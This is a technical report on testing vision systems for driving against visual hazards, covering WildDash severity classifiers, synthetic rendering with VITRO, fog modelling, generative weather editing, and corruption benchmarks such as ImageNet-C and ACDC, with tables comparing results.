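Labelling the severity of ten hazards in thousands of images took a lot of work, so the team trained prototype classifiers to do part of it. Each classifier uses ResNet50, a standard image network, to assign one of the three severities for one cluster. The team used about four fifths of the dataset for training and the rest for testing.

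The macro F1 in the table averages the F1 scores for the three severities, so the rare ones count as much as "none". The last column comes from the published counts and shows how many severe cases each classifier missed completely.

| Cluster | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Severe cases labelled "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variations | 94.4% | 39.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Bonnet | 93.1% | 90.4% | 8 of 206 |
| Overexposure | 91.4% | 69.2% | 27 of 90 |
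| Particles | 80.0% | 48.0% | 1 of 23 |
| Coverage | 79.5% | 61.2% | 24 of 108 |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 57.7% | 1 of 68 |
| Windscreen | 75.1% | 65.5% | 2 of 49 |
| Distortion | 73.5% | 39.1% | No severe cases |
| Occlusion | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38 of 468 |
| Blur | 53.0% | 44.2% | 17 of 63 |

The classifier with the highest accuracy, 94.4 percent, is nearly useless because it found only eight of the 64 test images with unusual vehicles or people. Answering "none" every time would have been right for 94.0 percent of the test images, since 997 of the 1,061 had no unusual vehicles or people.

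The particles classifier has a much lower accuracy but would be more helpful to someone looking for test images. It flagged 247 images as having low or high severity, including 66 of the 77 test images that contained particles. A person could therefore find most of the fog, rain and snow by looking at less than a quarter of the images. For six clusters, including overexposure and occlusion, Zendel and colleagues estimate that such filtering reduces the search effort about tenfold.

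The savings on raw video could differ because the team selected the WildDash images for their hazards. Hazards are rarer on an ordinary drive, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged images. According to the paper, 5,000 images are too few to train a classifier that reliably identifies hazards in arbitrary driving scenes.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The drop in performance from Cityscapes to WildDash has become much smaller. In *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, Backhaus, Luettel and Maehlisch (2025) used WildDash to test how well a newer network, Mask2Former, performs on unfamiliar scenes. They trained a teacher network on Cityscapes, used it to label further images, and included those images in a student network's training data. The table includes the 2018 result for comparison.

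| Network and training data | Cityscapes | WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 network, Cityscapes | 63.8 | 15.4 |
| Mask2Former, Cityscapes | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Mask2Former, Cityscapes and its unlabelled extra images | 77.8 | 50.2 |
| Mask2Former, 12 datasets | 78.3 | 66.5 |

Extra Cityscapes images improved the network's Cityscapes score but lowered its WildDash score by almost seven points. The 12 datasets, with 388,230 images, improved both scores. For these images, the teacher model could assign only classes compatible with the existing labels, which prevented many errors on unfamiliar scenes. When Backhaus and colleagues trained the same network without this restriction, its WildDash score did not improve.

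The 2018 and 2025 rows are not strictly comparable. Mask2Former had already been trained on ADE20K, a general dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. The two rows may also use different WildDash images. The 2025 study did not train on WildDash images, but it monitored the WildDash score during training, so the choice of when to stop may have slightly favoured WildDash. These differences hardly matter given that the score rose by more than 40 points.

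Other researchers test on unfamiliar scenes without using WildDash. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) surveys methods meant to work on new kinds of images and compares them on Cityscapes, Mapillary and BDD100K, an American driving dataset. A single score per dataset shows whether a method transfers, but not which hazards still cause it problems.

The WildDash website was still online in August 2026 and recommends the dataset mainly for testing. Its list of changes ends in June 2020, and in April 2026 the panoptic leaderboard had only three entries. First place, with a PQ of 32.4 percent on ordinary images, went to a baseline trained by Zendel and described in WildDash's *Algorithm Details* as "not a proper submission". The website archives older results after some months, so more teams may have taken part than are listed. A separate leaderboard for semantic segmentation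 includes an entry from the Robust Vision Challenge, a 2020 competition.

All three panoptic entries lost at least a third of their score on images with a severely obstructed windscreen. Their results for particles were less consistent. The top two entries had almost the same overall PQ, but particles lowered one's score by 22 percent and the other's by 42 percent. This cluster has perhaps a dozen severe images, so a few failures are enough to produce such a gap.

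## Producing test images for hazards that datasets lack

Some catalogued hazards are missing from the stereo datasets and hard to find even in public videos, so testers have to make their own images of them.

A catalogue entry is an informal specification for a test image. The location and parameter identify what to change, and the guideword gives the direction of the change. The consequence describes what has to be visible, and the hazard is the error to look for. In one entry from Zendel and colleagues (optomechanics, aperture, "as well as"), light reflected between the lenses projects the outline of the aperture onto the image, and the algorithm mistakes this ghost for an object. The test image therefore needs a strong light, a visible ghost and no real object where the ghost appears. The entry does not specify how bright the ghost should be, what else the scene contains or what the correct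 output is.

There are three ways to make the image:

| | Rendering a scene | Altering a photograph | Staging the hazard before a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | Nothing, unless the models come from measurements | The original scene and camera | Everything |
| Correct answer | Read from the scene model | Taken from the original, if the change leaves it valid | Measured or drawn by hand |
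| Control over strength | Exact | Exact with a formula, loose with a text prompt | Limited |
| Dangerous situations | Possible | Partly possible | Mostly impossible |
| Main weakness | May be easier or harder than reality | Traces of the original conditions remain | Cost and effort |

Staging works well for hazards in the camera itself. A tester can smear mud on a lens and photograph the same street with and without it. If nothing in the scene moves, the tester can also measure distances with a laser scanner before adding the hazard, so that the hazard does not disturb the scanner. Staging is a poor choice for weather and traffic accidents. EMC2's *VITRO*, a 2016 poster from a European project on embedded systems, mentions collisions and near misses as situations that limit testing with recorded images.

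### AIT's VITRO tools

AIT chose rendering and built a set of tools for it, VITRO, in the same project that paid for the catalogue. Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz describe the process, which has five steps:

1. Engineers write a domain model. It lists the objects that can appear, with their shapes and surfaces, and the rules that connect them, such as their relative sizes and positions. It also covers lighting, weather and cameras.
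2. They select the catalogue entries that matter for the application.
3. The software chooses values for everything the model leaves free, such as object positions. It either adds a hazard as a further rule or checks afterwards whether the hazard has occurred.
4. It groups similar candidates and keeps a representative of each group.
5. It renders the representatives and generates the correct answers.

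The output for each view is an image, a depth map and a segmentation map. All three come from the same scene model, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

The third step needs care because there are far too many combinations of values to render them all. Random values would leave some regions empty and crowd others. VITRO uses low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads the points evenly. For one parameter between 0 and 1, a sequence of this kind begins

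1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8

Each new value falls into a gap between earlier ones, so a team can stop at almost any point and still have covered the range fairly well.

*An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing* (2016), by Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, describes how the software handles sampled scenes that break the rules of the domain. The software tries another sample, and after a certain number of failures it uses a logic solver to look for a valid scene. If the solver finds none, the domain model contains a contradiction.

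Grouping similar images by comparing local pixel features can give unwanted results, according to a poster published by EMC2 in 2014. If the camera moves slightly in front of a brick wall, nearly every pixel changes but the test stays the same. Adding a child in front of a dark hedge makes a very different test, even though few pixels change. VITRO instead groups views by numbers taken from the scene, such as the visible fraction of an object, and treats views with close numbers as similar. The numbers have to reflect the hazard, because if they contained only object positions, the software might discard a view with glare as a duplicate of one without it.

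In one application, a home service robot had to find a box at many distances and angles. The robot's confidence score was reliable, but the robot recognised the box in only a few orientations.

Another application was an early version of Zero Gravity 3D, a Spanish system that checks the shape of factory parts while they are in free fall. The team measured the system's error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the measured surface and the true one. EMC2 reports that accuracy fell for complex shapes but did not depend on reflections or materials. Reflections are prominent in the catalogue, but a listed hazard may not affect a given system. Alternatively, the rendered reflections may have been too weak to cause trouble.

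### Fog at increasing density

Fog is entry ID 183 in the catalogue (medium, transparency, "less"). The entry describes a medium that is optically thicker than expected, so less light passes through and the lower contrast could cause wrong matches. The stereo version that Zendel reprints specifies fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

The usual formula for daytime fog is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

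t = exp(−b × d)

where J is the brightness of a point without fog, A the brightness of the fog itself, and I the brightness that the camera records. The fraction of light that gets through, t, depends on the distance d and the density of the fog b.

Suppose a pedestrian 50 metres away wears a coat with a brightness of 60 and stands just in front of a wall with a brightness of 140. The fog has a brightness of 200 and a density of 0.03 per metre, so t = exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. The coat's brightness rises to 169 and the wall's to 187. Because the fog adds the same amount to both, the difference between them is simply multiplied by t, and falls from 80 to 18.

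Rendering the same scene with increasing values of b gives a series of test images. Visibility in this table is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, about 3/b.

| b per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Difference between coat and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 49 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 29 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% | 18 |
| 0.05 | 60 m | 8% | 7 |
| 0.08 | 37 m | 2% | 1.5 |
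| 0.10 | 30 m | 0.7% | 0.5 |

If a detector finds the pedestrian at a fog density of 0.03 and misses him at 0.05, the team can render more images in between and might locate the failure at 0.042, where b × d is 2.1. If only contrast mattered, the detector would see the same pedestrian up to 70 metres away at a density of 0.03 and up to 35 metres away at 0.06. Engineers can compare these distances with the car's braking distance. A distant pedestrian is also smaller in the image, so the team should repeat the series at several distances.

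A single foggy photograph shows only whether the detector found the pedestrian in one fog, usually of unknown density. It also has no clear picture of the same moment for comparison, so a miss might be due to the pedestrian's pose rather than the fog.

The team has to decide what counts as correct at the lower end of the table. If the coat and the wall differ by half a grey level, rounding may give them the same value. The pedestrian is then still in the ground truth, but the image no longer shows him. This is a negative test case, and the system should report that it cannot see that far.

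The same formula works on photographs, but it needs the distance of every pixel. A renderer provides these distances, whereas the team has to measure or estimate them for a photograph. The formula also applies to amounts of light, and the values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to those. A photograph already contains sensor noise, which the formula weakens along with the contrast. In real fog, the sensor adds noise after the fog has weakened the contrast. Artificial fog on a photograph can therefore be easier for the vision system than real fog unless the team adds fresh noise. At night the formula fails for both rendered images and photographs, because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

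### Flare, reflections, dirt and rolling shutter

Some hazards depend on parts of the camera that a simple renderer leaves out. Many renderers treat the camera as a pinhole, with no glass in front of the sensor.

**Lens flare** arises when light bounces between glass surfaces inside the lens. A lens with n surfaces has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that can produce a ghost, so 14 surfaces give 91 possible ghosts. Each ghost is faint, since two reflections leave only one part in 40,000 of the light if each coated surface reflects half a percent. But the sun is a few hundred thousand times as bright as a sunlit street, so its ghosts can still be visible. Software can trace all these paths if it has the shape, spacing and coating of every surface, which manufacturers rarely publish. A simpler method adds a standard flare pattern around bright spots, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a setting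 for this. This is enough to test whether a detector tolerates flare, but not to predict where flare will appear in a particular camera.

**Interreflection** is light that travels between several surfaces before it reaches the camera. A path tracer can calculate it accurately by following many possible light paths for each pixel, but this is slow. Fast simulators often build reflections from what is already visible in the rendered image. The robot's own body is usually not visible there, so such a simulator could not produce ID 694, in which the robot sees itself in a mirror.

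Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft patch. A blurred mask laid over the image imitates mud reasonably well. Raindrops are harder to imitate because each one bends the light and shows a small distorted view of the scene. Stereo images need a different pattern of dirt or drops for each lens.

**Rolling shutter** occurs because many sensors read the rows of an image one after another. If this takes 20 milliseconds, a lorry crossing at 20 metres per second moves 40 centimetres between the first row and the last, so its vertical edges lean. A renderer that freezes the scene at one moment cannot reproduce this effect. A ray tracer can give each row its own time, and other renderers can draw the scene at several moments and combine rows from the resulting images.

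### Adding weather with generative models

Image generators offer another way to alter a photograph. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by text or another image. A driving world model generates video of a developing traffic scene. Neither needs a lens design or a formula for each hazard, but both give the user less control than the parameter b gives over fog.

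Some projects combine generative models with a simulator. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) records a drive in CARLA and replays the movements of every vehicle and pedestrian in fog, in rain and at night. The matching images then show the same objects in the same positions, which is practically impossible with real recordings. CARLA has no snow, and its images look artificial, so a diffusion model adds snow and makes wet roads more realistic.

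Other projects start from photographs. *RealWeather* (2026) uses a driving world model to add fog, rain and snow, including combinations such as dense snowfall over large puddles. Glare in the original photograph could make the model add unnatural precipitation unless a training stage had adapted it to real images. This is a problem when testing combined hazards, because a hazard already in the photograph can make the added one unrealistic. The model also produced plausible results for night scenes and fisheye cameras, but only visual examples support this.

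DriveWeather comes closer to a graded series, with seven conditions, including dense fog, droplets and glare, each at five levels. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) introduces the dataset, which has 29,750 image pairs for training and testing software that removes weather effects from images. If the 1,750 test images are evenly divided, there are 50 for each condition at each level. A team can use the five levels to find roughly where an algorithm begins to fail, as with fixed corruption suites, but cannot add levels in between without the software that generated the images.

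*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) aims to find conditions in which object detection fails. It uses a diffusion model to repaint part of an image around a car, truck or drone, with prompts such as glaring sun, reflections or dust storms. A second prompt discourages cartoons and low-quality pictures. Detection can also fail because of the generator's mistakes, such as a truck with a distorted edge, so someone has to inspect the images before attributing a failure to the prompted condition.

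### Keeping the labels correct

An edited image keeps the original's labels, which the edit can make wrong. For example, if a generator removes a distant cyclist while adding snow, the evaluation will count a missed detection even though the cyclist is no longer in the image.

The simplest check is to inspect the images by eye, though this takes much of the labour that synthetic data was supposed to save. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) added fog, night, rain and snow to driving scenes, then removed hallucinated images by hand. DriveWeather leaves out pairs that no longer lined up because something in the scene had moved.

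Another approach is to edit only the parts of an image that should not affect the answer, such as the background. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes earlier work that does this with diffusion models. This keeps the existing labels valid but rules out hazards such as occlusion, where the edit has to cover part of the object and the label has to change with it.

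A third approach needs no ground truth. The testing tools DeepTest, DeepRoad and TACTIC change the weather in an image and check whether a driving network still gives about the same output. A network that gives the same wrong answer for both images passes this test. The correct output can also change with the weather, since a car should slow down in fog.

### From synthetic failures to real ones

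Correct labels do not guarantee a useful test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulated test can mislead. A simulation that is easier than reality gives false confidence. If it produces failures that do not occur in reality, it raises false alarms, and engineers spend time on defects of the simulator.

The VITRO team encountered the second problem when testing a detector that light aircraft would use to spot other aircraft on a possible collision course. The synthetic scenes combined six kinds of flying object, from an Airbus to a flock of geese, with six skies and three kinds of ground. In scenes without any flying object, most false alarms occurred over cities. Murschitz and colleagues suspected that the rendered ground was too sharp, since haze and limited depth of field soften it in real video. False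 alarms became less frequent when the team added simulated haze, which they kept for the remaining tests.

The tests led to nine observations about the detector, and the team considers eight of them verified. The evidence for the eight varies:

- **Real video** supported four. Clouds caused little trouble, and slow objects were hard to detect. The other two were false alarms over cities and at mountain edges, for which the video showed only a similar problem with houses.
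- **The detector's design** explained three. For instance, it missed the geese because a noise filter removed such small shapes.
- **An argument about haze and blur** is all that supports the finding that haze reduced false alarms.

The problem with slow objects is the best evidence that a synthetic failure can predict a real one. After the synthetic test, the team searched its recordings and found the same problem with a hovering drone. The clip was unlabelled because nobody had considered it critical. However, this evidence comes from one prototype, and the team searched only for failures it already knew about, so it could not determine how many faults the synthetic test had missed.

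Evidence from other systems is mixed. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. They cite findings that simulated failures may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle and that different simulators can give different results for the same system. Most of the studies try to reduce the gap. Only 61 (26 percent) report more than one kind of measurement, such as measurements of both sensor data and driving behaviour.

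Better results after training are also only indirect evidence. In the Instruct Pix2Pix study, detectors trained with the edited images performed better in bad weather, and the Faster R-CNN detector improved most on real images. The edited images must therefore resemble real weather in some useful way, but a detector that fails on a particular edited image would not necessarily fail in the same real scene.

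According to *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), synthetic data can be relied on only if the model's average performance on real and synthetic images is similar and it also perceives them similarly. Similar average performance is not enough on its own. Suppose a team has 100 scenes in both real and synthetic form, and a detector fails on 20 of each. The averages are identical, but if the detector fails on both versions of only four scenes, 16 of the 20 synthetic failures are false alarms and the synthetic test misses 16 of the 20 real failures. Two random sets of 20 scenes would also share four on average, so the synthetic test predicts real failures no better than chance.

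The second condition is harder to check, and a realistic appearance is not enough to establish it. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) uses a generative network to make simulator images look more like photographs before testing on them. However, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) notes that quality scores for such translated images do not consistently track how perception systems behave. It proposes comparing the evidence that a fixed model relies on in paired real and synthetic images. For example, a detector might recognise a real car by its wheels and a rendered one by its unnaturally sharp outline. Both detections would be correct in clear air, but fog would affect them differently. *C-DFF* (2026) extends the comparison to concepts that people can name.

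As a more practical check, Murschitz and colleagues recommend comparing results on real and synthetic images at the start and adjusting the synthetic ones until the system behaves similarly on both. This requires real images, and few or none exist for a hazard that the datasets lack. A team can adjust its synthetic clear scenes this way and then add fog, but the fog remains unchecked until someone photographs real fog for comparison. Even a short series of real images, staged or recorded at known fog densities, would show whether the detector fails at about the density predicted from the rendered images.

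## Visual hazards compared with image corruption benchmarks

Making a test image for a single catalogue entry takes a scene model, a careful edit or a staged photograph. Most researchers who test vision networks use an easier method. They apply the same synthetic degradations, such as noise or blur at a set strength, to every image in an existing dataset and measure how far the score falls. Each of these degradations is called an image corruption.

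### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the basis for many later benchmarks. It starts from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that each have one correct label out of 1,000, such as "toucan". ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five severities each, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images therefore produce 3.75 million test images, which all keep their original labels.

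Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions. Earlier studies found that training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the network's error rate at each severity of corruption c, and A is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

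CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions:

mCE = (CE₁ + CE₂ + … + CE₁₅) / 15

Suppose a network mislabels 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of the images at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet mislabels 50, 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent. The network's corruption error for fog is then 250 / 380, or 66 percent.

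A network can improve its mCE by making fewer mistakes on all images, corrupted or not. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore first subtracts each network's error on clean images. If the clean error is 24 percent for the network and 43.5 percent for AlexNet, the relative value for fog is (250 − 120) / (380 − 217.5), or 80 percent, which reduces the network's apparent advantage by more than a third.

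| Network | Error on clean images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5% |

The first three rows are from 2019. By the relative measure, robustness had, if anything, declined between AlexNet and ResNet. The last two rows come from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which reports results for networks trained on distorted copies of the training images. AugMix combines simple operations at random, and DeepAugment passes each image through a second network with deliberately disturbed weights. Neither uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Together, they lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points and hardly changed its error on clean images.

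### Driving scenes and scene depth

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three object detection datasets, including Cityscapes. They average the detection score over all corruptions and severities (mPC) and divide it by the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60 percent of its score on the everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC and 50 percent on those in COCO. On Cityscapes, which has many small objects, it kept only 33 percent.

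The amount of pixel change is a poor predictor of the harm a corruption does. Impulse noise drastically affects detection even though it alters only a few pixels, while fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact. The five severity levels therefore only compare versions of the same corruption, and level 3 fog is not equivalent to level 3 noise.

ImageNet-C also treats each photograph as flat. Its fog is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance, so a distant house may be as clear as a nearby one. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with 20 corruptions, most of which use scene depth. Its fog follows the formula given earlier for rendered fog, its motion blur is stronger for near objects, and its defocus blur keeps a chosen range of distances sharp. With a full 3D model of a room, the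 software can also add lamps, cast shadows or move the camera until one object hides another.

Few datasets include depth, so the software can estimate it with a network. In a test with three corruptions, a model's errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their defocus blur with blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80. This shows that the simpler method resembles a more elaborate one, but neither set of images came from an out-of-focus camera.

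The benchmark can also grade some hazards that involve several objects. One segmentation model's score for a fridge stayed the same until other furniture hid half of it, but the model's score for a couch fell steadily as soon as any of the couch was hidden.

### ImageNet-C in the catalogue's terms

Zendel describes the hazards in CV-HAZOP as mostly reductions in the quality of sensor data, a description that would also fit image corruptions. The mapping below, which was made for this report, shows how far the two lists overlap. It places each corruption at the CV-HAZOP location where the effect that Hendrycks and Dietterich describe would first arise.

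| Corruption | Effect it imitates | CV-HAZOP location | Closest parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Sensor noise in low light | Observer: electronics | Quality |
| Shot noise | Random arrival of light particles | Observer: electronics | Quality |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Observer: electronics | Quality |
| Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Observer: optomechanics | Focusing |
| Frosted glass blur | Frosted window or panel | Object | Transparency |
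| Motion blur | Fast camera movement | Observer: optomechanics | Viewing position |
| Zoom blur | Camera rushing towards an object | Observer: optomechanics | Viewing position |
| Snow | Falling snow | Medium | Particles |
| Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Observer: optomechanics | Transparency |
| Fog | Fog | Medium | Transparency |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | Light sources | Intensity |
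| Contrast | Lighting and object colour | Light sources | Intensity |
| Elastic | Small areas stretched or squeezed | Medium | Texture |
| Pixelation | Enlarged low-resolution image | Observer: electronics | Resolution |
| JPEG | Lossy compression | Observer: electronics | Quantisation and sampling |

Some rows are debatable. Motion blur could be listed under the electronics, since a shorter exposure would reduce it, and contrast could be listed under the object. The elastic corruption has no obvious physical cause, and shimmering hot air is only the nearest match.

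Nine of the 15 corruptions fall under the camera location, one under single objects, and none under the algorithm or relations between objects. In the annotated copy of the catalogue, single objects and relations between objects together account for 496 of the 1,470 rows, about a third. Reclassifying a few debatable rows would not close this gap.

The corruptions are most useful for hazards in the camera's electronics, which ordinary datasets cover least. The 2017 stereo audit found no accepted example of any of these hazards. Five of the corruptions imitate such defects, and software can add them to any clean image.

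### Hazards that a filter cannot add

Corruption software applies the same rule to every photograph regardless of its content. This makes it fast, but it cannot reproduce hazards that depend on the layout of the scene. The next table lists some of these hazards and whether 3D Common Corruptions covers them.

| Hazard | What the software would need to know | In 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
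| Mirror | What stands opposite the mirror, often outside the image | No |
| Transparent object | What lies behind it and how it bends light | No |
| Repeated pattern, such as a fence | Where the pattern fits into the scene | No |
| Several light sources | The shape of every surface they light | Yes |
| One object hiding another | The shape and position of both objects | Yes |

Another obstacle is that editing a photograph can make its labels wrong. Blurring a picture of a toucan doesn't change its label, but adding a glass door to a scene would change the correct distances for a stereo algorithm.

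Corruption benchmarks have advantages for hazards that a filter can imitate. A team can corrupt a whole dataset without taking new photographs, repeat exactly the same test on a later network, and plot the network's score against the strength of the corruption. The hazard catalogue provides no images, and an audit may find only one image for an entry. The catalogue also has no common scale of strength. WildDash has three levels of severity, but people assign them by eye.

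The hazard catalogue is broader than the corruption benchmarks and lists different causes of the same defect separately, so it is more useful for deciding what to test. The benchmarks are better for measuring how much of a known problem a system can tolerate.

### ACDC: real fog, night, rain and snow

Synthetic fog is useful evidence only if it affects networks much as real fog does. Testing this requires labelled photographs of real bad conditions, which are expensive to produce. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded several days of driving in Switzerland and chose 4,006 images, about 1,000 each of fog, night, rain and snow. They drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match every image to a clear one of the same place.

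Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty, then used the clear image and the original video to label what weather or darkness had obscured. A separate mask records the areas where the labels changed in the second step. Testers can use this mask to reward a network for low confidence where people could not have been sure. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours in total.

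The table shows mIoU in percent for three segmentation networks, trained either on Cityscapes or on ACDC itself.

| Network | Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
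| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Night was the hardest condition for all six. The order of the networks also reversed with the training data, as HRNet was the best of the three after training on ACDC and the worst after training on Cityscapes, although it scores 80.4 percent on Cityscapes itself. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to clear weather. When they trained it on both datasets, it scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 percent on ACDC, so robustness did not reduce its accuracy in clear conditions.

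ACDC covers few hazards but has many images of each. The ACDC paper counts only 10 images of fog and 13 of night in the first version of WildDash. But WildDash also covers dirty windscreens, lens distortion and other hazards that ACDC was not designed to include. Each ACDC recording has only one adverse condition, so the dataset has no rain at night.

### From synthetic corruptions to real conditions

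Researchers disagree about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make the sceptical case. They tested 204 ImageNet networks and corrected for the fact that a better network usually does better everywhere. Their measure, effective robustness, is

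ρ = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the standard images)

where β is the accuracy on the new images that ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy typically reach. If such networks typically get 63 percent and this one gets 65, ρ is 2 points.

The new images included ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Usually, only training on much more varied data helped, and even that did not always help.

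Hendrycks and colleagues tested the claim with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that reduced errors on ImageNet-C's blurs also reduced errors on the real ones. Their published error rates for ten networks on the two kinds of blur correlate at 0.87.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They compared how segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes scored on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC.

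| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Corrected for accuracy on standard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Four kinds of blur | Blurry photographs | 0.87 (calculated here) | No |
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 | No |
| Snow | ACDC snow | 0.87 | No |
| Frost | ACDC fog | 0.68 | No |
| Fog | ACDC fog | 0.35 | No |
| Brightness | ACDC night | 0.27 | No |

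The high and low values are more consistent than they seem. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise or blur to help with it. Without the correction, a generally better network scores higher on both tests, which raises the correlation and probably inflates the figures for ACDC. This effect matters less for the blurry photographs, because the network with the fewest errors on them was no more accurate than the basic ResNet-50 on clean images.

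The results for single conditions are more useful for testing for a particular hazard. The weak link between brightness and night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. Flat synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog less well than frost did, although frost has a different cause, so a corruption's name does not guarantee that it can stand in for the real hazard. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, depending partly on how many categories they cover and how balanced those categories are.

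A correlation shows whether networks rank similarly on both tests, but not whether they improve by the same amount. For ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on synthetic blur from 65% to 45%, but on real blur only from 58.7% to 51.7%.

The gap was wider in driving scenes. Michaelis and colleagues also trained the detector on copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks, so that it would rely less on texture. The gains below are relative changes in the detection score, calculated from the published results.

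| Test condition | Standard training | With repainted copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 41% |
| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 40% |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 5% |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 3% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 1% |

Part of the difference is due to the mild weather in BDD100K, where images labelled as rainy often show only a wet road. The standard detector lost less than 1 percent of its score on these images, so the method had little to recover. The detector lost 28 percent at night, but the method recovered only a small part of that loss.

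The evidence supports using image corruptions to help choose between networks, but a safety case for driving in fog still needs data from real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues go further than this evidence when they conclude that researchers need not photograph bad conditions, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats their conclusion.

### Driving benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks test whole driving systems as well as detectors. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares vision-language-action models, which plan a car's path from camera images and a navigation command. It scores the models' four-second plans for recorded scenes on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results from November 2026.

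| Model | Clean | Blur | Half brightness | Strong JPEG compression | Mean of five corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 89.24 | 90.40 | 89.77 | 89.93 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.21 | 89.91 | 86.54 | 88.62 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.22 | 87.98 | 88.29 | 88.49 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 84.20 | 80.41 | 82.87 | 83.92 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.98 | 88.18 | 88.05 | 87.96 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 83.77 | 84.10 | 85.18 | 84.59 |

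AutoVLA scores almost four points higher than NoRD on clean images but lower under corruption. Synthetic snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38.

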